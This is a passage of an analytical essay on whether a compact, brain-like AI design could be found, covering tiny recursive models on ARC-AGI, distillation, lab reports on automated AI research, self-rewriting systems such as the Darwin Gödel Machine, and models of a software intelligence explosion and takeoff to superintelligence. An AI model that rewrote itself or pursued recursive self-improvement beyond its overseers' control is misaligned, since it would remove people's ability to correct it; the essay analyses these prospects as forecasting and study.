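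1. The fast module updates its memory *f* using that memory, the slow module's memory *s* and the question: *f* ← Fast(*f*, *s*, *x*). It does this twice.
2. The slow module updates its own memory once: *s* ← Slow(*s*, *f*).
3. Both steps happen again, and an output layer converts the slow memory into an answer grid.

The next pass starts from the memories left by the last one, and there can be up to 16 passes. Each module has four layers and each pass contains six updates, so a full run applies 384 layers, all reusing the same 27 million weights. In training, the weights change after every pass, so the network learns to improve on whatever answer it has. A learned score determines when to stop working on one training puzzle and move to the next.

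Wang and colleagues trained HRM on about 1,000 puzzles and no text. They reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed most of the machinery. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network of two layers. It keeps a current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, and alternates between two updates:

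*z* ← Net(*x*, *y*, *z*), six times
*y* ← Net(*y*, *z*), once

The network updates its notes when the question is included in its input and revises its answer when the question is left out. These seven updates make up a round, and each pass has three rounds. With up to 16 passes again, the network runs up to 336 times on one puzzle. It has 7 million weights and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, lists the network's paper as the winner of the 2025 paper award.

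TRM also solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Much of the improvement came from one change in training. TRM traces each error back through a whole round, whereas HRM traces it through only the last update of each module. When TRM used HRM's shortcut, it solved only 56.5%. Using four layers instead of two, with about the same amount of computation, lowered TRM's score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that bigger networks memorize such a small training set, but has no theory to support this.

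The "tiny" in TRM's name describes its weights better than the whole system. TRM trains on about 1,000 altered versions of each ARC puzzle, and each version has its own list of 512 numbers. For the 960 puzzles used with ARC-AGI-1, that makes about 490 million numbers, 70 times the 7 million weights. Training took around three days on four H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP if they ran at full speed. GPT-3 took 300 times as much compute to train, but it learned to write about almost anything, whereas TRM learned one kind of puzzle.

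### Where the scores came from

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, in tests using puzzles its developers had never seen. The first score is impressive for a network of its size and shows that HRM was not simply fitted to the public puzzles.

ARC Prize then replaced parts of the system one at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size, with no special tuning, scored within about five points of HRM, so the fast and slow modules contribute little to the score. Repeated passes contribute much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score. Most of this benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first pass than a network trained with only one.

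HRM trains on the example pairs from the same puzzles it will later have to solve, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 training puzzles and trained HRM on only these example pairs, its score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's performance therefore comes from fitting each test puzzle separately, and general experience with puzzles adds about ten points. ARC Prize compares this to program synthesis, in which training writes a small program for each puzzle into the weights.

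When HRM answers, it receives the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It must learn during training what each identifier stands for, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier is new to it. A person seeing the examples for the first time can attempt the puzzle without retraining.

TRM works the same way. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much TRM depends on the identifier, using a trained copy that ARC Prize had released. Normally TRM answers 1,000 rotated, reflected, shifted or recolored versions of a puzzle, and the most common answer is used as its final answer.

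| Condition | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 versions with voting | 40.00% |
| One attempt, no voting | 29.25% |
| Voting, with a blank identifier | 0% |
| Voting, with a random identifier | 0% |

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier acts as a key to a stored program, which the network then carries out. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not look inside the network. They also found that TRM reached 38.25% after its first step and 40.5% at the end, so the loops add little once training is over, at least for this copy and these puzzles.

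McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, tested whether the shared network had learned anything general. The ARC Prize contest allows about 1/32 of the computation that TRM's training takes, so McGovern trained a copy on public puzzles beforehand and adapted it to the hidden ones during the contest. If the network already contained a general set of tools, learning new identifiers to select the right tools should have been enough. Learning only the identifiers scored near zero in trials on public puzzles. Retraining all the weights worked better, and the contest entry reached 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Two other copies, pre-trained for longer on different sets of puzzles, did worse.

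The altered versions also give the network human knowledge in the form of extra examples, because the programmers knew that a rule usually still holds when the grid is rotated or its colors are swapped.

Loops help more with Sudoku, where the rules never change and a solution can take a long chain of deductions. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes STRM, a successor to TRM that merges the answer and the notes into a single memory. Some parts of this memory change quickly and others slowly, and only the slow parts produce the answer. STRM solved 85.1% of the hard Sudokus with 8 passes, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) also found that looped networks kept correcting cells over 16 steps, while a plain transformer did not improve. Looping can therefore get a long computation out of few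 weights. But a hand-written search program solves any Sudoku almost instantly, so success at Sudoku is not a sign of general ability, just as Deep Blue's success at chess was not.

### The gap to scaled networks in 2026

In 2025, TRM beat DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests, but Grok 4 scored higher, with 66.7% and 16.0%. The gap between small systems and the best LLMs has since grown. The best small-system result that Glass and colleagues cite comes from the Universal Reasoning Model, a looped transformer with twice TRM's layers and twice the training time. For large models, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

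| System | Year | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2025 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 2025 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 2025 | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| STRM | 2026 | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The small networks' scores are for public puzzles, which were easier for HRM than the hidden ones. The scores are still remarkable for systems trained on no text, but a year of work by many groups has raised them by only a few points.

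ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that players get no instructions and have to discover the goal. To score each level, the number of actions a person needed is divided by the number the AI needed, and the result is squared, with a maximum score of 100%. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%.

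ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. The two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder cautions that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and may have trained it on similar games. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor.

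HRM and TRM can't easily enter this contest, because they learn each puzzle from solved examples and ARC-AGI-3 provides none. Glass and colleagues report no result on it for STRM. In the summer of 2025, Tufa Labs won a preview contest on an early version of ARC-AGI-3 with StochasticGoose, a small image-processing network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58%, but the games and the scoring were different then, so the figure isn't comparable with Astra's.

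Some of the best results on ARC-AGI-3 involve compact programs, but a large trained network writes them. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Opus 5 writes a short program that reproduces how each game behaves, and revises it when a prediction fails. Over the 25 public games, it recorded 742 concepts in code and withdrew 143 of them. It cleared every level and scored 99.9, compared with 40.7 for Opus 5 without code, though in 22 of the games the run that counted came after practice sessions. The programs are short and readable, as Ruthenis wants a world-model to be, but the games are simple, and Opus 5 itself required an enormous training run.

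### Small models taught by large ones

Many small LLMs now do things that only the largest could do a few years ago, and people sometimes cite them as a sign that compact designs are near. Most of them got much of their ability from distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model.

Suppose the training text contains "She poured the milk into the glass". A model trained on text alone learns only that the last word was "glass". A teacher can supply a probability for every possible word, perhaps 40% for "glass", 25% for "bowl", 15% for "jug" and almost nothing for "carpet". The student adjusts its weights to match the whole list, so it gets information from one sentence that the teacher had to learn from many. In another version of the method, the teacher writes full solutions to problems and the student learns to imitate them.

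In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared training a model directly with training it to imitate a larger one. Direct training by reinforcement learning brought a model with 32 billion weights to 47.0% on a mathematics competition for high school students. The same starting model reached 72.6% after imitating examples written mostly by R1, which is about 20 times larger.

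So a small network can hold more skill than developers know how to train into it directly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run capable AI on modest hardware. But someone has to train the teacher first. If training the teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP and training the student took 10²², the first student required 1.001 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Each later student of the same size would add only 10²² FLOP, but only for someone who has the teacher or can buy its outputs. HRM and TRM had no teacher, so although they are narrow, they are better evidence about compact designs than a distilled chatbot is.

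### Learning from less text

Since 2023, the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge have invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a 12-year-old has heard, or on at most 10 million. The training text includes transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. The organizers score the entries on tests of grammar, language understanding and similar skills.

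The winning design in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly failed. The 2024 winner combined two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. The organizers found that entries that used more training computation tended to score higher. A good score on these tests shows a command of English sentences, but not the ability to learn a trade or carry out a long project.

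NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest that the company Q Labs started in 2026, explicitly trades computation for data. Entrants get 100 million fragments of web text and may use as much computation as they like. In March 2026 Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency, meaning the best entry predicted text as well as a standard model trained on a billion fragments. That entry used a group of large networks with 18 billion weights in total. The Chinchilla rule of 20 fragments per weight recommends a network of 5 million weights for 100 million fragments, so the entry was 3,600 times the recommended size.

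Slowrun cut the gap between an LLM's training data and a child's from five orders of magnitude to four by spending far more computation on each piece of text, much as a child's brain does on each word. This kind of sample efficiency would help laboratories that are running out of text, but not someone who has only a few chips.

### Companies betting on a new idea

Investors have put several billion dollars into companies whose founders think scaling up LLMs is not enough. These companies have different goals, and few are looking for a design that is cheap to train.

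**Flapping Airplanes** raised $180 million in January 2026 to build models that learn from much less data. Its founders treat the brain as proof that such learning is possible but do not plan to copy it closely, and the company's name refers to this approach. The company had no system to show when it launched.

Ndea, which combines deep learning and program synthesis, comes closest to seeking a compact design in the sense used here. One of its researchers, Konstantin Schürholt, led the ARC Prize analysis of HRM. The analysis usefully shows the limits of another group's method, but it doesn't present a design from Ndea.

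**AMI Labs**, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun wants AI to learn how the world behaves by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel or word. The best-known test of this idea is V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while he was still at Meta. It needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple movements with a robot arm, but it had first learned from over a million hours of video, so this approach still starts with a great deal of data.

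**Safe Superintelligence**, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that today's models generalize far worse than people and that the field needs new research ideas. He said he had views on how to fix this but could not discuss them freely. Outsiders therefore have almost nothing to judge his ideas by except his record, which includes AlexNet.

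None of these four companies has published a result showing a general learner that matches an LLM with a small fraction of the computation. They are young, and at least one is deliberately secretive, so the lack of such a result is weak evidence about what they may find.

### Would someone have found it already?

A skeptic can argue that thousands of capable people have looked for better learning methods for decades, and that their failure suggests there is nothing to find, since a compact design would be worth a lot of money and cost little to test.

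Their failure is stronger evidence against a findable compact design if the search was likely to succeed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a design exists. If the search so far had a 90% chance of finding an existing design, its failure should lower that estimate to 9%. If the search had a 50% chance, the estimate should fall to 33%, and if it had a 10% chance, only to 47%.

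Byrnes responds to this objection in *Foom & Doom 1*. Besides the wheeled suitcase, he mentions Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which moves some of the wood closer to where players hit the ball and became popular only in 2025. His better comparison is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. No one concludes from this that no proof exists or that it would have to be immensely long, since mathematicians have often needed decades to find arguments that look short and elegant afterward. He thinks a simple core of intelligence could be equally hard to find.

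The comparison shows only that a long search can miss something simple. Byrnes relies on the brain as evidence that there is something simple to find.

The history of HRM supports both sides. ARC Prize notes that its main ingredient, running a network repeatedly on its own output, resembles the Universal Transformer, a design from 2018. The idea had been public for seven years before a small company in Singapore used it to reach 40% on ARC-AGI-1, and a researcher with four chips improved on it within months. Large laboratories can evidently leave an idea unused even when it takes little computing to test. On the other hand, once the HRM paper appeared, posts about it drew over 4 million views, ARC Prize published its analysis about two months later, and Glass and colleagues cite more than twenty follow-up papers. Researchers quickly test a small system that shows unusual promise. They are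 most likely to miss ideas that show no promise until several parts are in place, and the design of the cortex may be one of these.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, uses Lindy's law to estimate a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. Alexander answers the objection that the easy discoveries are gone by arguing that growing fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant. He adds that AI research has grown unusually fast and will soon have help from AI systems, so he expects the next paradigm to arrive sooner than Lindy's law implies.

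The rule is very sensitive to the choice of the last comparable advance. It puts the 25% point at a third of the time elapsed since then:

| Last comparable advance | Years elapsed by 2026 | 25% chance of another within |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length, 2024 | 2 | 8 months |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years |

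All four dates come from Alexander's list. Someone who thinks human-level learning needs a change as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron would get 20 years from the same formula.

His 25% also covers any new paradigm of the right size, including ones that aren't compact. Modern deep learning and the transformer both worked best for people with more computation. If one new paradigm in five were compact, which is only a guess, the chance of a compact one within three to five years would be about 5%.

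## Whether AI systems could find the design themselves

AI systems might discover a compact design themselves. Developers already hand much of their research to LLMs, and if LLMs take over the rest, millions of copies could search for learning methods that people have missed. The compact design would then be a result of scaling, and a company that already had a very large network would probably own it first.

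In an article on whether a shortage of data could hold AI back, Forethought describes how this might happen:

1. Developers scale up LLMs until they match people at AI research.
2. The LLMs improve AI software inside a data center and become far better at research, though perhaps not at much else.
3. They produce a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.
4. The new algorithm learns ordinary jobs from the messy kind of data that people learn from, which companies could collect in a few months.

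Forethought argues that an algorithm developed on virtual tasks could still work in the real world, because learning algorithms generalize well even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a strong player of either game, and the transformer works for images and sound although researchers developed it for text.

This is a good answer, but the learner in the third step, though it would need little data, may still need a lot of computation, as the NanoGPT Slowrun entry did. Whether the successor would be compact depends on how far and how quickly automated research can reduce training computation.

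### How the feedback loop works

The second step is what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays about the same. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give the example of a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

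Suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two AIs finish in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 50% more papers than the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Which of these happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time required changes by a factor of

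2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and if *r* is 0.6, each takes about 59% more.

### Forethought's three parameters

Forethought's August 2025 paper adds an initial speed-up and a ceiling to this loop. The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AI has fully automated the research. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labor, but progress speeds up much less because the number of chips for experiments stays the same. In a simple economic calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, since they also duplicate each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies this by 30^0.5,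 or 5.5, for a total of about 15. Forethought chose a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because less capable AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

For *r*, Forethought uses a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It started from a historical estimate for image recognition and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | *r* afterward |
|---|---|
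| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Some improvements come after the main training | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop growing | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a direct estimate, and Eth and Davidson give it an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4. Several of the adjustments are larger than the gap between the median of 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so the median is weak evidence that progress would accelerate.

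The third parameter is how much software can still improve before it reaches a ceiling, which Forethought estimates to be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. In the model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches that ceiling.

With these inputs, Forethought estimates a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. The calculation assumes that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. Forethought says it does not have much confidence in the specific numbers.

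Duplicated work also makes the loop less sensitive to *r* than Eth and Davidson's formula implies. In the August paper, the exponent (1−*r*)/*r* is multiplied by another parameter, whose median is 0.3. The table below compares the two versions, assuming that the first doubling takes 30 days and *r* stays constant.

| Version | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
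| Simple formula, *r* = 1.2 | 27 days | 19 days | 6 months |
| Simple formula, *r* = 0.6 | 48 days | 190 days | 14 years |
| With duplicated work, *r* = 1.2 | 29 days | 26 days | 8.5 months |
| With duplicated work, *r* = 0.6 | 34 days | 52 days | 20 months |

Under Forethought's assumptions, however, ten doublings of software would reduce the computation needed for training about 32-fold, not a thousandfold. Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. It assumes that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure, while training efficiency has doubled every six. At that ratio, ten doublings of software would come with only five doublings of training efficiency.

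The largest published training run is 500 times the middle estimate for a human lifetime, and closing that gap would take about 18 doublings of software. Forethought's median speed-up implies that the first doubling would take 11 days. Allowing for duplicated work and holding *r* constant, all 18 would take about five months at *r* = 1.2 and a little over two years at *r* = 0.6. So even a loop that is slowing down could close the gap fairly quickly, provided that full automation happens and speeds up research eightfold. The gains would also have to carry over to small training runs, and many past gains did not.

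The model extrapolates the kind of improvement that researchers have made so far. Forethought leaves out the possibility that AI finds a radically different paradigm, and says that this could make progress much faster than the model allows. Brain-like AGI would be such a paradigm, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely automated researchers are to find it.

### If progress needs larger training runs

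The estimates of *r* come from years when training runs were growing quickly, but in a software intelligence explosion they would stop growing. Forethought's article on data suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with training computation held constant, which would halve *r*, and describes this as a very plausible way for the explosion to fail. Forethought's analysis of scale-dependent improvements found about the same slowdown.

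Halving the median of 1.2 gives 0.6, but this probably counts the same problem twice, because Forethought had already lowered *r* from 3 to 1.7 to account for it. Halving the 3 instead gives 1.5, and the same proportional cut for 2030 lowers that to about 1.05. On these assumptions, *r* is too close to the threshold for the evidence to show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case with the formula

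*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If an AI's capability is limited by either the quality of its algorithms or its training computation, whichever is lower, then better algorithms stop helping once computation is the limit. Automated researchers could then make many discoveries that they couldn't use until someone built a bigger data center.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found methods that work best in large training runs because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for other kinds. If so, AI systems working with a fixed number of chips might turn to methods that earlier researchers neglected, possibly including a compact design. But academics and hobbyists with few chips have always had a reason to look for such methods.

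Scale-dependent improvements could also make an intelligence explosion more likely, according to Forethought's analysis. If training runs first grow to 10³² FLOP, automated researchers might discover many methods that are useless at today's scale. But these methods would need very large training runs, so they would not be compact.

### Computation for experiments

AI systems can't find out whether a learning method works just by thinking about it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

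Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for computation. If it substitutes easily, a huge automated workforce could make rapid progress on a fixed number of chips. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, most of that workforce would have nothing to do. In their first model, work and computation were strong substitutes. In their second, which allowed for experiments that have to grow along with the leading AI models, the two were needed in nearly fixed proportions.

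Whitfill and Wu warned that their data were limited, and the later paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues calls the findings inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say it is unclear whether experiments must keep growing with the largest training runs.

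Eth and Davidson give several reasons why AI systems might not need so much computation to find the design. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. AI systems could catch bugs before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, human researchers guessed that having a tenth of their computation would slow them down by only 40%. But small experiments can also mislead, as they did with Kaplan's rule.

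This obstacle matters less for a compact design than for a better LLM, because researchers could test a compact design at full size instead of guessing how it scales. The computation in a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run would be enough for 500 such tests if each used the middle estimate for a human lifetime, or 25,000 if each used Byrnes's figure for brain-like AGI. Automated researchers could therefore try many ideas.

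Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, which limits how fast one generation of AI can follow another. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. With a compact design, training might take weeks from the start.

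Eth and Davidson also mention that a shortage of chips might push automated researchers toward building AI without any training, by designing its knowledge and reasoning explicitly. This comes closest to what early writers expected, except that a scaled network would do the designing. The suggestion is speculative, since Eth and Davidson do not explain how AI systems would overcome the problems that defeated Cyc.

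### Methods that nobody has written about

An LLM can work with transformers because its training text includes millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use them. If an LLM invented something equally important, no such material would exist for the invention. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax.

The tax exists because LLMs still need many more examples than people do. Forethought expects the first LLMs that match human researchers to do so through speed, numbers and wide knowledge, but to remain worse at learning new things. They might therefore match people when using existing methods, then fall behind again when using new ones they invent. Adding papers about a discovery to the next model's training text would help only a little, because an LLM does not learn a technique well from a handful of papers.

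Forethought thinks developers can manage the extra work of teaching LLMs a new technique. An LLM could generate millions of examples of the technique in use, or researchers could improve how LLMs learn from a few examples. The extra work would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Even if every new paradigm took 50% longer to master, each could still take less time than the one before.

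Forethought makes the same reply about data quality. When AI surpasses the human experts whose work it learns from, it can no longer improve by copying them and has to construct better examples itself. Forethought expects this to slow progress only once, when AI passes the human level.

The reply about the tax is convincing for a series of moderate changes to LLMs, but less so for a completely different learning method. The first such method might be the hardest to master, and LLMs would have to master it while still poor at learning from a few examples. If they succeeded, the new system would learn well from little material, and the tax would disappear.

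### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Automation is likely to start with research tasks where success is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making a trained model run efficiently than with inventing new architectures, because testing an architecture is expensive.

Progress could come in a burst and then stop if AI can improve only part of the training process. For example, if training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one's computation to zero would cut the total only by half. Some kinds of improvement, such as adapting software to a chip, also have a natural limit.

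*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of AI research. Greater efficiency gets more work out of the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so doing far more of the automated ones is of limited use while people remain slow at the rest. A more efficient LLM with the same weaknesses would improve only efficiency. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computation.

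Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at improving benchmark scores but remain less effective at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They add that a narrow system might still find a highly sample-efficient algorithm while being optimized only to raise a score. A compact design should take few resources to check, which makes it a better target for narrow systems than most breakthroughs are.

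### What the laboratories report in late 2026

Chan and colleagues collect the figures that AI companies publish about their own work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early that year. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

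OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

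These figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit from looking advanced. They also measure activity more than progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better algorithms. Staff surveyed for the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. In a METR survey of technical workers, the estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic has not found that its pace of AI progress has doubled in a sustained way.

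Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research projects with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that LLMs are getting better at research judgment as well as routine coding, although Anthropic was evaluating its own models.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

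(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the first quantity, which is essentially *r*, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They estimated the third at 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

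Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high an estimate. If productivity only doubled, it rose about 4% per point.

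However, the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the threshold falls to 8% and the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself. If scale dependence reduces *r* to 0.5, the threshold rises to 31%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger, because each new model seems to help researchers more than the last.

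Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They calculate that if *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there are no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Improving LLMs this quickly would not necessarily produce a compact design, because companies can use every efficiency gain to train a more capable model on the same chips.

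### Programs that rewrite themselves

Some existing systems look more like seed AI because they change their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, is a program that uses an LLM to write software. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the newer system tests its changes instead:

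1. It picks an earlier version of itself from an archive.
2. That version reads a record of its failures and edits its own code.
3. The new version tries a set of programming problems.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive, and its score affects how often later rounds choose it.

After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. It had, for example, improved its tools for editing files and added a step to compare several solutions before choosing one. The underlying LLM stayed the same throughout these rounds. The improved code also helped when the researchers switched to a different LLM, which suggests that the gains came from the code around the model.

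Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves programs that its users supply. LLMs propose changes, an automatic test scores the changed programs, and the best ones become the starting point for more changes. One result was a 23% speedup of a key calculation in the training of Gemini, the family of LLMs that AlphaEvolve itself uses. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed |
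|---|---|---|
| Seed AI, as Yudkowsky imagined it | Its own methods of learning and reasoning | Nothing, in principle |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, instructions and working procedure | The LLM, the tests and the rules for running the archive |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people ask it to improve | The LLMs, during each run |

AlphaEvolve can help improve the LLM it is built on, but only through Google's engineers and a full training run. Neither system can directly replace its LLM's way of reasoning with a better one, because that lies in the weights and not in editable code. Both could still help find a compact design. A system like AlphaEvolve could search directly for a learning algorithm if someone could write a good automatic test of general learning.

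### Byrnes's dissent

Byrnes thinks LLMs may help people write code and run experiments, but he doesn't expect them to discover and develop the missing core of intelligence on their own. This follows from his belief that LLMs are much better at using what they have learned than at working out something unfamiliar. The paradigm tax is a milder version of the same concern. Forethought treats it as a difficulty that developers can overcome, whereas Byrnes would expect LLMs to get stuck.

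Even if he is right, better tools could help human researchers find a compact design sooner. But the discovery would still depend on people having the right idea, and millions of LLM copies could not replace them.

A further rise in Anthropic's 26% would not refute Byrnes, because LLMs could do all the work of improving LLMs without leaving that paradigm. It would count strongly against him if a group of LLMs, with no person choosing the direction, invented an unfamiliar learning method and developed it into a system that learns new subjects from as little material as a person needs. A more modest test would be to train an LLM only on text from before 2017, give it enough chips for experiments and see whether it invents the transformer. Success would be hard to reconcile with his view, but failure would be weaker evidence in his favor, since an LLM trained on so much less text would probably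 be a worse researcher in every respect.

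## How fast takeoff would be if a compact design worked

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest importance to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Byrnes thinks takeoff would last at most two years with a compact design. Greenblatt expects it to last between six months and a few years by any route, with some chance of a decade. Their estimates overlap, and they disagree more about the design's earlier versions. Byrnes thinks hardly anyone would notice the design until it was close to superintelligence, while Greenblatt expects weaker versions to be doing valuable work by then.

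### A takeoff that needs little research

Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has four steps:

1. A system that doesn't learn by imitating people does nothing impressive until its designers have nearly finished it.
2. From that point, 0 to 30 person-years of research separate it from superintelligence.
3. Training runs are short and cheap, so they don't hold the work up for long.
4. Takeoff therefore lasts between no time at all and two years, even if the AI contributes nothing to its own improvement.

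Byrnes calls a system "impressive" if, for example, it helps with AI research, opens up a large new market or convinces many people that general AI is near. LLMs passed that point long ago. He compares the stage before that point to the current state of probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that calculate with uncertain quantities, which beats other methods on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiasts and niche customers but is ignored by most people.

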